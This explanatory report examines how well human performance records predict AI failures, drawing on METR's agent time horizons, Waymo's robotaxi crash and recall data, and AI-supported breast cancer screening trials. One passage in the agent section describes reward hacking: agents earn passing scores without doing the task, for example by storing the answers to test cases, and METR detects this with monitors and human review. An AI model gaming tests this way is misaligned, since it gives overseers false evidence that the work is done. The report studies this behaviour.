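Tasks that take people the same amount of time can also differ greatly in difficulty for an agent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had been a coin toss, six attempts at a task would all have ended the same way only 3% of the time, so something other than length must decide most of these outcomes. A manager with 30 two-hour jobs could use the horizon to estimate how many the agent will fail, but not to choose which ones to give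 to a person.

### The latest horizons

METR's estimates have grown from 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model could do nearly all the tasks in the test, few of which are very long. When METR (2026) left out the tasks whose text is public, the estimate fell to 7 hours and 11 minutes, mainly because this removed a handful of machine-learning tasks on which the model did very well. In May 2026 METR began to warn that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

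METR has since added longer tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) cites a report by The Information that models including GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

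The November update also included work that a computer can't easily grade, and models did worse on it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A long horizon on programming tasks with clear answers is therefore weak evidence about work that requires judgment, even if that work takes people much less than a week.

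Horizons may be much shorter in everyday use too. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures from OpenAI and Google on their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios depend on the extrapolation, but with a gap that large, a project that looks safely within an agent's reach on a benchmark could be far beyond it in a company's own code.

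### A constant risk of failure

A 50% horizon is of limited use to most companies, which need an agent to succeed far more often than that. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposes a simple way to predict success at other lengths. He assumes that the agent has the same chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. The probability of success is then

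0.5^(t / h)

The horizon h works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. With a 4-hour horizon, the agent has an 84% chance of completing a 1-hour task, because four such hours in a row give 0.84 × 0.84 × 0.84 × 0.84, or about 50%. An 8-hour task is like two 4-hour tasks, so the chance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%. To find the longest task with a 99% success rate, we solve 0.5^(t / 240) = 0.99 for t in minutes:

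t = 240 × ln 0.99 / ln 0.5 = 3.5 minutes

The table compares these predictions with METR's formula for the same 4-hour horizon, with β set to 1.

| Time a person needs | Success under Ord's model | Success under METR's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 96% | 94% |
| 1 hour | 84% | 80% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 25% | 33% |
| 24 hours | 2% | 14% |

Ord explains the constant risk by supposing that a long task is a chain of smaller ones and that failing any of them ruins the whole. This would also mean that agents are bad at recovering from their mistakes, whereas a human programmer who breaks the refund page will often notice and repair it within an hour.

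Ord drew his curve over METR's results for six agents and judged that it fitted about as well overall as METR's own curve, better for some agents and worse for others. That counts somewhat in favour of his curve, since it has one adjustable parameter and METR's has two. But he describes the evidence as only suggestive and did not run a formal comparison.

The 80% horizons offer one check on Ord's model. If risk is constant, an agent's 80% horizon should be 0.32 times its 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so its 80% horizon should be 19 minutes. METR estimated 15, which is close given how noisy the estimates are. Across all the models, however, Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, not the predicted factor of about three. Agents seem to fail short tasks more often than constant risk would imply.

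### What later work found about the curve

The METR analysis from March 2026 compared about a dozen ways of fitting the curve. One was a Weibull survival curve, which includes Ord's model as a special case but lets the risk of failure rise or fall as a task goes on. It predicted results on held-out groups of tasks about as well as METR's usual formula, so the data don't clearly favour one explanation of why success declines. The best predictions came from the usual formula with one slope, β, for all the models, so a forecaster gains little by fitting a separate slope to each model.

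The analysis also found that agents occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy, and that these failures distort the whole curve, which can change the forecast for a day-long task. To measure the effect, METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours. Both changed because the curve could drop more steeply without the failures on short tasks.

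Results from repeated attempts at the same task are harder to reconcile with a simple reading of Ord's model. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if METR's fitted curve gave each task's true success rate and attempts were independent, an agent would have got the same result on every attempt in about 60% of cases. The actual figure was 83%. This is likely because some tasks carry more risk per minute than others, as Ord had already suggested.

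When tasks differ in risk, average success falls more slowly with task length than a single constant risk would predict. For example, if an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half of the tasks and 16 hours on the other half, its average success rate is (6% + 84%) / 2 = 45% at 4 hours and (0.4% + 71%) / 2, or about 36%, at 8 hours. With a single constant risk, it would have fallen from 45% to 20%. So the model could be right about each kind of task and still forecast a mixed batch poorly, unless the company can tell the two kinds apart.

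Human success also falls as tasks get longer, but apparently more slowly. In METR's data, people succeeded about 50% of the time on tasks of 1.5 hours. If the risk of failure were constant over time, their success rate would fall to about 6% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%. This may be because people are better than agents at correcting earlier mistakes. However, Ord points out that the human figures combine strong and weak programmers, which would flatten the curve in the same way as mixing easy and hard tasks. If people do recover better, a company that uses its programmers' record to predict an agent's failures will underestimate how quickly they increase with project length.

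### Where human time stops working

In a note published by METR in January 2026, Thomas Kwa listed the limits of the method. The largest is that horizons depend on the type of work. They are similar for mathematics and software but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks where an agent uses a computer by looking at the screen, partly because of poor perception. An agent with a 4-hour horizon in programming might therefore have a horizon of only 2.4 to 6 minutes when clicking through the retailer's old stock system. Kwa estimates that Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world is about 2 minutes.

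The time a task takes humans can also be a poor predictor of AI success within a single type of work. METR found only a low correlation between the two on tasks about understanding videos. Nguyen and Fithian also cite Mertens and colleagues (2026), who found that human time predicted AI success poorly across a broad range of economically useful tasks. That result is more relevant to a refund desk than METR's own, since refunds have little in common with machine-learning research.

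A job's price can't replace the time it takes a human as a predictor of whether an agent will succeed. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark consists of about 1,400 freelance programming jobs, with the amount the client paid for each. OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success, although one would expect a $1,000 job to take longer than a $100 job and to be harder for an agent. Kwa doesn't know why. One guess is that a freelancer's price may reflect the client's budget or hurry as well as the hours involved.

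Kwa and colleagues found that, among tasks that take humans equally long, agents also succeed less often on the "messier" ones. They measured messiness by scoring their longer tasks on 16 features common in real work, such as limited resources and surroundings that change while the agent is working. The agents still improved over time at a similar rate on messier and less messy tasks.

The forecast also depends on whose time the company records. METR timed some repairs from its own software projects and found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The agents' results fitted the contractors' times but were worse than the maintainers' times would predict. Suppose the retailer's own engineer usually fixes a fault in 20 minutes. Under Ord's model, an agent with a 4-hour horizon would have a 94% chance of fixing it. But if a newcomer would need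 between 100 minutes and 6 hours, the agent's chance would be between 75% and 35%. A company is most likely to have a log of its own staff's hours, which could therefore make an agent look much more dependable than it is.

High reliability is even harder to forecast. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very diverse tasks in each band of length, which matches the rule of three for a 1% failure rate. The METR suite had only 228 tasks in total. The share of faulty tasks would also have to be far below 1%. If 2% had wrong answer keys, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would come out as zero. Kwa thinks some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. Companies would rely most on forecasts at these rates, where the forecasts are weakest.

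### How often the people failed

METR's human participants failed 272 of 558 attempts (49%) on the longer tasks and 13 of 249 (5%) on the tasks that take seconds. METR left all of these failures out when it calculated how long tasks take. According to Kwa, people often failed for reasons that had nothing to do with the task.

Leaving out failed human attempts can make a hard task look short. If one person finishes in an hour and three give up after six hours, the task counts as an hour long. ErnestScribbler (2026), in the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons with failed attempts included. The horizons rose by 28–47% because the tasks that agents had passed now counted as longer. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, so the pace of progress is a much more robust result than any one agent's horizon.

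The discarded failures could also be used to test whether human errors predict agents' errors, which can't be done with the times of successful attempts alone. Two tasks can have the same length even if most people fail one and nobody fails the other. A researcher could check whether agents fail more often on the task most people fail.

### From hours to bugs

A software team can at best use human time to estimate how often an agent will fail. To plan tests and reviews, the team also needs to know what kinds of failure to expect. Programmers have logged and classified their bugs for decades, so the team might start from its own bug tracker and assume that an agent will make similar mistakes.

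Kwa and colleagues read the transcripts of 63 failed attempts by two OpenAI models, a November 2023 version of GPT-4 and the later o1. Transcripts can show what went wrong, which a pass-or-fail score doesn't.

| What went wrong | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor planning or choice of tool | 4 | 6 |
| Wrong calculation or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Stopped too early | 8 | 16 |
| Repeated an action that had already failed | 12 | 2 |
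| Other | 1 | 1 |

A bug tracker would prepare the team for wrong calculations and perhaps for poor planning. It would have few entries for the kinds of failure in the next two rows, which account for 20 of GPT-4's 31 failures and 18 of o1's 32. Programmers also abandon work, but they rarely leave finished code that someone could file a bug against. If the team kept records of late and cancelled projects, it would find these failures there.

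The mix of failures also changed quickly. Repeating a failed action was GPT-4's most common problem and nearly disappeared with o1, while stopping too early doubled. The samples are small, both models are now old, and o1 was failing on harder tasks because it had solved more of the easy ones. Still, a team that had designed its checks around GPT-4's failures would have been checking for the wrong problems in o1.

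An agent can get a passing score without doing the task as intended. For example, an agent asked to speed up a refund calculation might store the answers to the test cases and look them up. METR checks for these "reward hacks" using language models and keyword searches, and several people then review the suspicious attempts. Programmers cut corners too, but teams ordinarily write tests on the assumption that whoever wrote the code was trying to make it work. METR has also found that agents' results drop substantially when graders judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. Tests built around a team's past bugs could therefore pass code that an experienced colleague would reject.

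A comparison of human and agent bug rates can depend on whether bugs are counted per line or per feature. Suppose engineers write a set of features in 1,000 lines with 6 bugs, and an agent writes the same features in 3,000 lines with 12. The agent's code has fewer bugs per thousand lines (4 versus 6) but twice as many per feature. Managers may also give agents easier jobs, which would make the agents' code look safer than it is.

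The two bug rates don't show whether the engineers' record predicts what kinds of bugs the agent will write. If 3 of the engineers' 6 bugs and 6 of the agent's 12 come from failing to validate customer input, the record correctly predicts that half of the agent's bugs will be of this kind, even though the agent made twice as many such mistakes. The team could keep its existing test for invalid input and expect it to catch half of the agent's bugs. But if 5 of the agent's 12 bugs are calls to functions that don't exist, a mistake the engineers never made, the team will need a new test.

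## What human crash records predicted about robotaxis

Records of human driving cover both crashes and miles driven, whereas software teams seldom know how much work their bug counts cover. Police have filed crash reports for decades, and US government agencies estimate how many miles people drive in each urban area and on each type of road. Robotaxis have now driven far enough to test forecasts based on those records. Most of the evidence concerns Waymo, because other operators publish little or nothing about their mileage.

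### How many crashes the human rate predicts

The simplest forecast is that a robotaxi will crash as often per mile as people do on the same kinds of road. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, tested it for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that insurers fund. From 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. People drove 222 billion miles in the same urban areas, leaving out freeways, which the driverless cars didn't use at the time. Police recorded 4.06 crashes for every million of those human miles, so the forecast for Waymo is

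49.957 × 4.06 ≈ 203 crashes

The researchers counted 64, which is 68% fewer (95% interval 60% to 75%).

The institute had made a more detailed forecast in 2020. Its researchers examined the causes of more than 5,000 police-reported crashes, according to the trade magazine Automotive Fleet. IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* estimated that self-driving cars would avoid about a third of them if the cars only saw better than people and never became incapacitated. A one-third reduction would have left Waymo with about 135 crashes.

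The lower count doesn't refute the 2020 forecast, which assumed that the cars would take the same risks as people. The researchers said that avoiding the other two-thirds of crashes would require programming the cars to put safety ahead of speed and convenience, and Waymo has probably done some of that. The crash files could show how much human risk-taking contributes to crashes, but not how cautious a company would make its cars.

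### Which crashes to count

The count of 64 depends on how serious a collision had to be for the researchers to include it. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required robotaxi companies to report crashes under its Standing General Order. Until the order was changed in 2025, it covered almost any contact, however slight. After removing duplicates and incidents that weren't crashes on public roads, Teoh and colleagues still had 372 reports from Waymo's driverless cars. Counting all of them would give 7.4 crashes per million miles, 83% above the human rate.

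That comparison would be unfair, because people don't call the police about every scratched bumper. The researchers read each report and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police about the crash if the car had no expensive sensors or company name. They answered yes for 25 crashes and maybe for 39, and counted both groups. If they had counted only the 25 clear cases, Waymo's total would have been 88% lower than the human rate predicts.

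These are judgments, and the reports often lack detail, but one rough check doesn't depend on those judgments. Teoh and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of US crashes are never reported to the police, so the full human rate should be above 8 per million miles. Even if all 372 of Waymo's reports counted as crashes, its rate would be slightly below that.

Waymo's lead also depends on which human drivers it is compared with. The police record includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so the lead over the careful driver whom regulators use as a standard must be smaller than 68%, though nobody has measured how much smaller.

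Estimates of the average human crash rate differ even for one city. Waymo's own comparison, which covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, shows 82% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark. For San Francisco, that benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo raises the police figure because 32% of injury crashes go unreported, but the same adjustment would raise 1.27 only to 1.87. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from geography. Teoh and colleagues average over the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo gives more weight to the streets where its cars drive most.

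At the higher human crash rate, Waymo's 82.4 million miles in the Bay Area would have led to 553 injury crashes, and at the lower rate, 105. Waymo had about 55, fewer than either prediction. But a forecaster in 2022 with no robotaxi data would have had to choose between two human rates that differ fivefold.

### One conversion factor for every city

The institute's results for single cities don't support the idea that Waymo's cars always crash at about a third of the human rate. If they always did, the human record would still be very useful, because a forecaster could multiply any city's human crash rate by 0.32 to predict Waymo's.

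| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Crashes at the local human rate | Actual crashes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 131 | 31 | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 38 | 25 | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 21 | 6 | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 0.6 | 1.9 | 2 | 4% more |

(The local forecasts add up to 192, not 203, because Waymo did more of its driving in San Francisco, where the human rate is lowest.)

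Applying the factor from Phoenix to San Francisco would have forecast 9 crashes instead of 25. Austin had too few crashes to settle anything, since two are compatible with a true rate anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to almost four times the human rate.

Police reporting seems to account for part of the difference between cities. In San Francisco, 53% of the recorded human crashes injured or killed someone, compared with 29% in Phoenix, although people had injury crashes at almost the same rate in both cities. Many minor crashes in San Francisco therefore probably go unrecorded. Arizona also requires a report when damage reaches $300, whereas California's threshold is $1,000. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's rate was 75% to 81% below the human rate in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, so scaling the human rates by a single factor would have predicted Waymo's rates much better,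 but this result rests on only 14 crashes. In Waymo's own larger data set, the reduction in injury crashes ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco.

The same data allow a crude test of whether human crash records predict where robotaxis will crash. Waymo's human benchmark for injury crashes varies more than threefold across five cities, from 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The rate for Waymo's cars varies less, from 0.52 in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. Los Angeles has the highest Waymo rate but the second-lowest human benchmark.

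More specific predictions of where or when robotaxis will crash are mostly untested, and Jang's similarity scores for cities didn't detectably improve the forecasts. Teoh and colleagues report that 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. They couldn't calculate crash rates because they didn't know how many miles each group drove at night, so the difference may only reflect robotaxis doing more of their driving at night.

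### The human rate against Waymo's own

Waymo's earlier crash rate was a better guide to its later crashes than the human benchmark was. In an older version of its safety page, Waymo reported 0.71 injury crashes per million miles through December 2025. Over the next six months, its cars drove another 92 million miles in the same four cities. They would have had about 65 injury crashes at the old rate and about 300 at the human benchmark. They had roughly 54, calculated by subtracting the older totals from the newer ones.

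A forecaster could also have combined the two records by reducing the human benchmark for the new miles by 82%, the reduction Waymo had achieved so far. That gives 55, which is almost exactly right. But chance alone could easily move a count of this size by 15 in either direction, so the result doesn't show that the combination is better than Waymo's own rate.

Atlanta, which the older totals left out, is weak evidence for the opposite conclusion. Waymo's cars have had about 7 injury crashes there in 8.6 million miles. The fleet's rate in the other cities predicts 6, and the reduced human benchmark predicts 10. Both are much closer than the unadjusted human rate, which predicts 56. Once Waymo had tens of millions of miles of its own, the human record made no detectable difference to the forecast.

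### What kinds of crash

If robotaxis drove like people but more carefully, every kind of crash should have fallen by about the same proportion. The table uses counts from Teoh and colleagues to show how many crashes of each kind would be expected at human rates over Waymo's 50 million miles. Some crashes appear in more than one row.

| Kind of crash | Expected at the human rate | Actual |
|---|---|---|
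| Waymo hits the car ahead | 22 | 2 |
| Another car hits Waymo from behind | 22 | 13 |
| Side impact or other angled collision | 59 | 23 |
| Sideswipe | 39 | 9 |
| Only one vehicle involved | 27 | 4 |
| Involving a cyclist | 2.5 | 3 |

Crashes in which the robotaxi hit the car ahead fell by 91%, but crashes in which it was hit from behind fell by only 40%. This makes sense because better software can prevent most of the crashes a car causes but has less influence over the driver behind. The row for cyclists contains only three crashes, so its worrying result is weak evidence. Waymo's later figures show 9 injury crashes with cyclists, compared with the 65 expected from its benchmark.

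Mileage limits this comparison to Waymo. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) includes the other operators by comparing only the kinds of crashes that occur. The human data come from a national sample of police-reported crashes. For the robotaxis, Jang used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to assign each incident to one of the categories in the police data based on its written account. Of 2,450 incidents, 828 occurred from 2021 to 2024, the years for which human data exist, and up to 576 of those involved cars with no driver on board.

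Jang then excluded minor incidents in several different ways and accepted only differences that appeared every time, which left two. The share of crashes involving a single vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for robotaxis as for human drivers. The share in which one vehicle turned across another's path, usually a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large.

For rear-end crashes, Jang compared how often robotaxis were the striking car with how often they were the struck one. The number of times a car is struck is a rough measure of its exposure, since anyone on the road can be hit from behind. Among human drivers the ratio is 1, because each crash has one car in each role. For robotaxis it was 0.121 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.23), meaning they struck another car about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck. In the institute's data, robotaxis were the striking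 car in 2 crashes and the struck car in 13, which gives a similar ratio of 0.15.

In the institute's figures, people ran into robotaxis 40% less often than into human drivers, though the interval just includes no difference. This is some evidence against the objection that robotaxis' low ratio is partly a sign of bad driving, with abrupt braking causing other drivers to hit them. However, Jang finds that robotaxis are unusually often stationary when hit. In same-direction sideswipes, 65% were stationary, compared with 6% of human-driven cars. It is unclear from the data whether they were waiting sensibly or had stopped in an awkward place.

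### Problems in the federal crash data

Some seemingly distinctive features of robotaxi crashes come from how companies fill in crash report forms. Waymo enters "none" as the operator of a driverless car, while Cruise, which stopped driverless service in October 2023, entered a remote operator. A researcher who selects "none" to find driverless crashes therefore gets 455 from Waymo and one from all other companies combined.

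Towing is also a poor sign of a serious crash, because companies collect a robotaxi that can't resume driving itself even if the damage is slight. Jang counted 791 crashes in which only the robotaxi was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was. When Jang treated any tow as serious, crashes while reversing seemed ten times as common among robotaxis as among human drivers. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no reversing crashes remained.

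The companies also write the crash accounts, and the language model's classifications tended to follow their version. In 26 crashes the recorded points of contact showed that the robotaxi had struck the other car, but the model classified only 7 that way. Jang therefore used the contact points for the rear-end ratio. Overall, the model's crash types matched the recorded data 74% of the time. Its errors on single-vehicle crashes made robotaxis look more like human drivers, so the true difference there is probably larger. The result for turns is less certain, because nothing in the forms directly identifies turning crashes, and one of Jang's checks couldn't rule out that coding errors explained the result.

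Even with these problems, police categories described robotaxi crashes well. Only 3 of Waymo's 64 crashes fell under "other or unknown". An engineer who used the human record would have listed the right types of crash but misjudged how common each would be. Front-to-rear collisions make up about 17% of the injury crashes in Waymo's human benchmark, but 48% of those its cars have had.

### How severe the crashes are

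The gap between robotaxis and human drivers widens as crashes get more severe. The institute found that Waymo had 32% of the human rate for crashes worth reporting to the police. Waymo's own figures are 18% of the human rate for crashes with any injury and 5% for those with a serious injury or death (3 crashes, compared with 58 expected from the human benchmark). The company counts a serious injury only once a police report confirms it, so the last figure could rise.

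Empty cars explain some of this. A human-driven car always has someone in it who could be hurt, but Waymo's car was empty in 31 of its 64 crashes. Teoh and colleagues found that 81% of the crashes with empty cars caused only property damage, compared with 55% of those with passengers. If the empty cars had carried people and injured them as often as the occupied cars did, the number of injury crashes would have risen from 14 to roughly 19, still about three-quarters fewer than the 74 expected at the human rate. Across all operators, Jang attributes to empty vehicles about 42% of the apparent difference in how often a crash injures someone.

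Waymo had no fatal crashes in 50 million miles, but that distance is too short to be informative about deaths, because the human rate predicts only 1.1 fatal crashes over it.

Averages also do little to predict the single worst event. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Teoh and colleagues write that this crash and one in 2018, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, were each enough to shut down the programme responsible. A forecaster could have expected such collisions, because police files contain many cases of drivers hitting pedestrians. The dragging was harder to predict from those files, because a driver who knew that someone was under the car would nearly always stop.

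### Failures that leave no crash report

Some of Waymo's best-known failures involved no collision, so none of these rates include them. Waymo's mandatory recall reports to NHTSA describe several of these failures. Waymo wrote the reports itself, but they give dates and causes that news stories often lack.

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars began to drive past school buses that had stopped for children. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a software release dated 20 August, which changed how the cars predicted what other vehicles would do. The cars already had a feature to keep them from obstructing buses. After the update, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was in the way and drive on while the red lights were still flashing. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.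 Topka (2025), an NHTSA official, noted in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* that the Austin school district had documented 19 incidents.

Human driving records gave ample reason to expect trouble around stopped school buses, since drivers pass them so often that Austin's buses carry cameras to catch them. But the cause was not predictable from these records, because people who stop for a school bus rarely start moving again out of concern that they are delaying it. The records also could not have shown that the trouble would start in September. Waymo's own record could not have shown this either, because the feature had not caused this behaviour before the update.

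Waymo installed a fix by 17 November 2025. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company considered the fix sufficient and would not suspend service near schools, although officials in Texas had asked it to. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether the bus's signals were on. The assistant answered "No" and the car drove past, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by US accident investigators. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. This time a person made the mistake, but police records of drivers would not contain mistakes of this kind.

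Nobody has published how many stopped buses Waymo's cars encounter, so we can't calculate the rate at which the cars pass them. The cars may pass stopped buses less often than human drivers do, but the city would still have a fault shared by thousands of cars.

A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 left Waymo cars stalled. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* says that the company had to take them off the road because they couldn't operate without working traffic signals. Human drivers also meet dark signals during power cuts, and the usual rule is to treat the junction as an all-way stop, so anyone listing hard situations from human experience would have included this one. But a confused human driver hesitates and then edges across, and human records contain no case of a whole fleet getting stuck at the same time.

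Flooded roads were equally foreseeable, because people drive into floods too. On 20 April 2026, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty Waymo on a 40 mph road detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The company recalled 3,791 vehicles and, until it had a permanent fix, kept them off fast roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding.

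The freeway recalls are the clearest example of correlated failures. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes five incidents on 19 April 2026 in which Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco area drove between cones into closed lanes. Human drivers also stray into roadworks, so a forecaster could have planned to test for that, but human crash records gave no reason to expect seven cars to do it on one day. The institute's favourable crash rates didn't help either, because they didn't cover freeway driving.

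Waymo updated the software in June and returned to the freeways. In November 2026, California barred its cars from freeways after further incidents in construction zones, and Waymo stopped using freeways across the country. It then filed two more recalls. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that they covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. One recall again concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other followed a collision at a junction where a police officer was directing traffic. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the car had followed the officer's directions before something temporarily obstructed the officer.

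According to the same article, NHTSA has opened an inquiry into whether the school bus fix worked, because most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix. Two of the company's failures have therefore recurred after a recall meant to end them. Police records could have supplied a good list of situations to test before Waymo's cars encountered them, but by the summer of 2026 Waymo's own recalls were a better guide to its next failures.

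## What radiologists' records predicted about AI in breast screening

An AI system and a radiologist can read the same breast scan, whereas robotaxis and human drivers never meet exactly the same traffic. For decades, screening programmes have also kept good records of how many women they screen, how many they recall for further tests and how many of those turn out to have cancer. They also count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear scan and before the next scheduled one. Within two or three years, researchers can therefore tell which readings were wrong. The software gives one answer per scan, so the results apply less directly to agents that work in many steps.

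Radiologists' results are fairly similar across programmes. In Germany, screening had a sensitivity (the share of cancers found) of 69.9% to 71.7% from 2011 to 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. In southern Denmark, it found 73.9% of 2,041 cancers, as Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues (2023) report in *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*. Two radiologists read each scan in both programmes. In Denmark, specificity (the share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared) was 97.9%.

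Sensitivity depends heavily on which cancers researchers count. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues tested Google's system on scans from 115,973 women in five services of Britain's NHS (*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, 2026). It found 91% of the cancers that radiologists had detected at the time, but only 54% when the researchers also counted interval cancers and those found at the next screening three years later. The first radiologist to read each scan found 44% of this larger group.

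### The MASAI trial

The strongest evidence about error rates comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard or AI-supported reading between April 2021 and December 2022. In the standard group, two radiologists read each scan. In the AI-supported group, software scored each scan from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the scans that scored 10, and one read the rest. The software also helped the radiologists look for cancers.

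Participants were assigned to groups at random, so radiologists' results in the standard-reading group are a good forecast for the AI group. The detection rates below come from an expert position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, and the other results come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026).

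| Result | Standard reading | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Sensitivity | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' records predicted the specificity of screening with AI exactly, but the cancer detection rate they predicted was much too low. Establishing this took a very large trial. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim analysis of 80,033 women that found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that could still have been due to chance.

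The human forecast for interval cancers was roughly right. The rate of these cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly did so.

AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but prevented at most about 0.2 interval cancers per 1,000. Most of the additional cancers would therefore not have been found before the next screening. Some may never have caused harm, but according to the position paper, a real benefit is more likely because most were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Finding these cancers earlier also accounts for most of the rise in sensitivity, which would still have reached 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.76) = 78% if the interval rate had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000.

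The trial showed that a programme can use the software to reduce its reading work by 44% without an obvious increase in missed cancers. Radiologists still read every scan, so the trial can't show how the software would perform alone.

### AI in routine use

A large German study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025), examined AI in everyday screening. According to the position paper, cancer detection was 18% higher with AI, and a recall was 20% more likely to lead to a cancer diagnosis. The study wasn't randomised, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gain. But the forecast based on human detection rates was again too low.

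*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026), a smaller study in north-east Scotland, supports the same conclusion. Among 10,889 women, routine screening found 106 cancers and AI helped find 11 more. The study also ran into problems that no record of radiologists' misreadings would contain. The scans of 4,992 other women never reached the AI because an old piece of code ended the session after 30 minutes of inactivity. The hospital could discover this error only by installing and using the system. The AI also left 1,260 scans unread because they were of kinds it wasn't meant to handle.

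### Which scans each one gets wrong

Elhakim and colleagues adjusted their software to find as many cancers as the first radiologist, 1,301 of the 2,041. The radiologist found 1,262 of the cancers that screening had caught and 39 of the interval cancers, while the software found 1,162 and 139, so each found at least 100 cancers that the other missed.

The method produced part of this difference. A cancer counts as caught at screening only if radiologists caught it, which favours them among screen-detected cancers. When only the software flagged a scan, nobody did a biopsy to check.

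Three other studies report the overlap directly. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* covers 454 cases in South Korea of breast cancer survivors who developed cancer in the other breast. AuntMinnie's *AI-CAD could improve breast cancer detection* covers 24,543 women, of whom 148 had cancer. AuntMinnie's *False-positive DBT findings differ between AI, radiologists* covers false alarms on three-dimensional mammograms.

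| Errors | Total | Both wrong | Only AI wrong | Only radiologists wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cancers, survivors | 249 | 145 (58%) | 38 (15%) | 66 (27%) |
| Missed cancers, screening | 20 | 3 (15%) | 12 (60%) | 5 (25%) |
| False alarms | 541 | 71 (13%) | 233 (43%) | 237 (44%) |

In the Korean study, the AI missed 69% of the cancers that radiologists had missed but only 16% of those they had found. Error consistency (kappa) was 0.54. The AI and the radiologists missed 145 of the same cancers, compared with about 85 expected if their errors had been independent, so the radiologists' misses were quite informative about the AI's.

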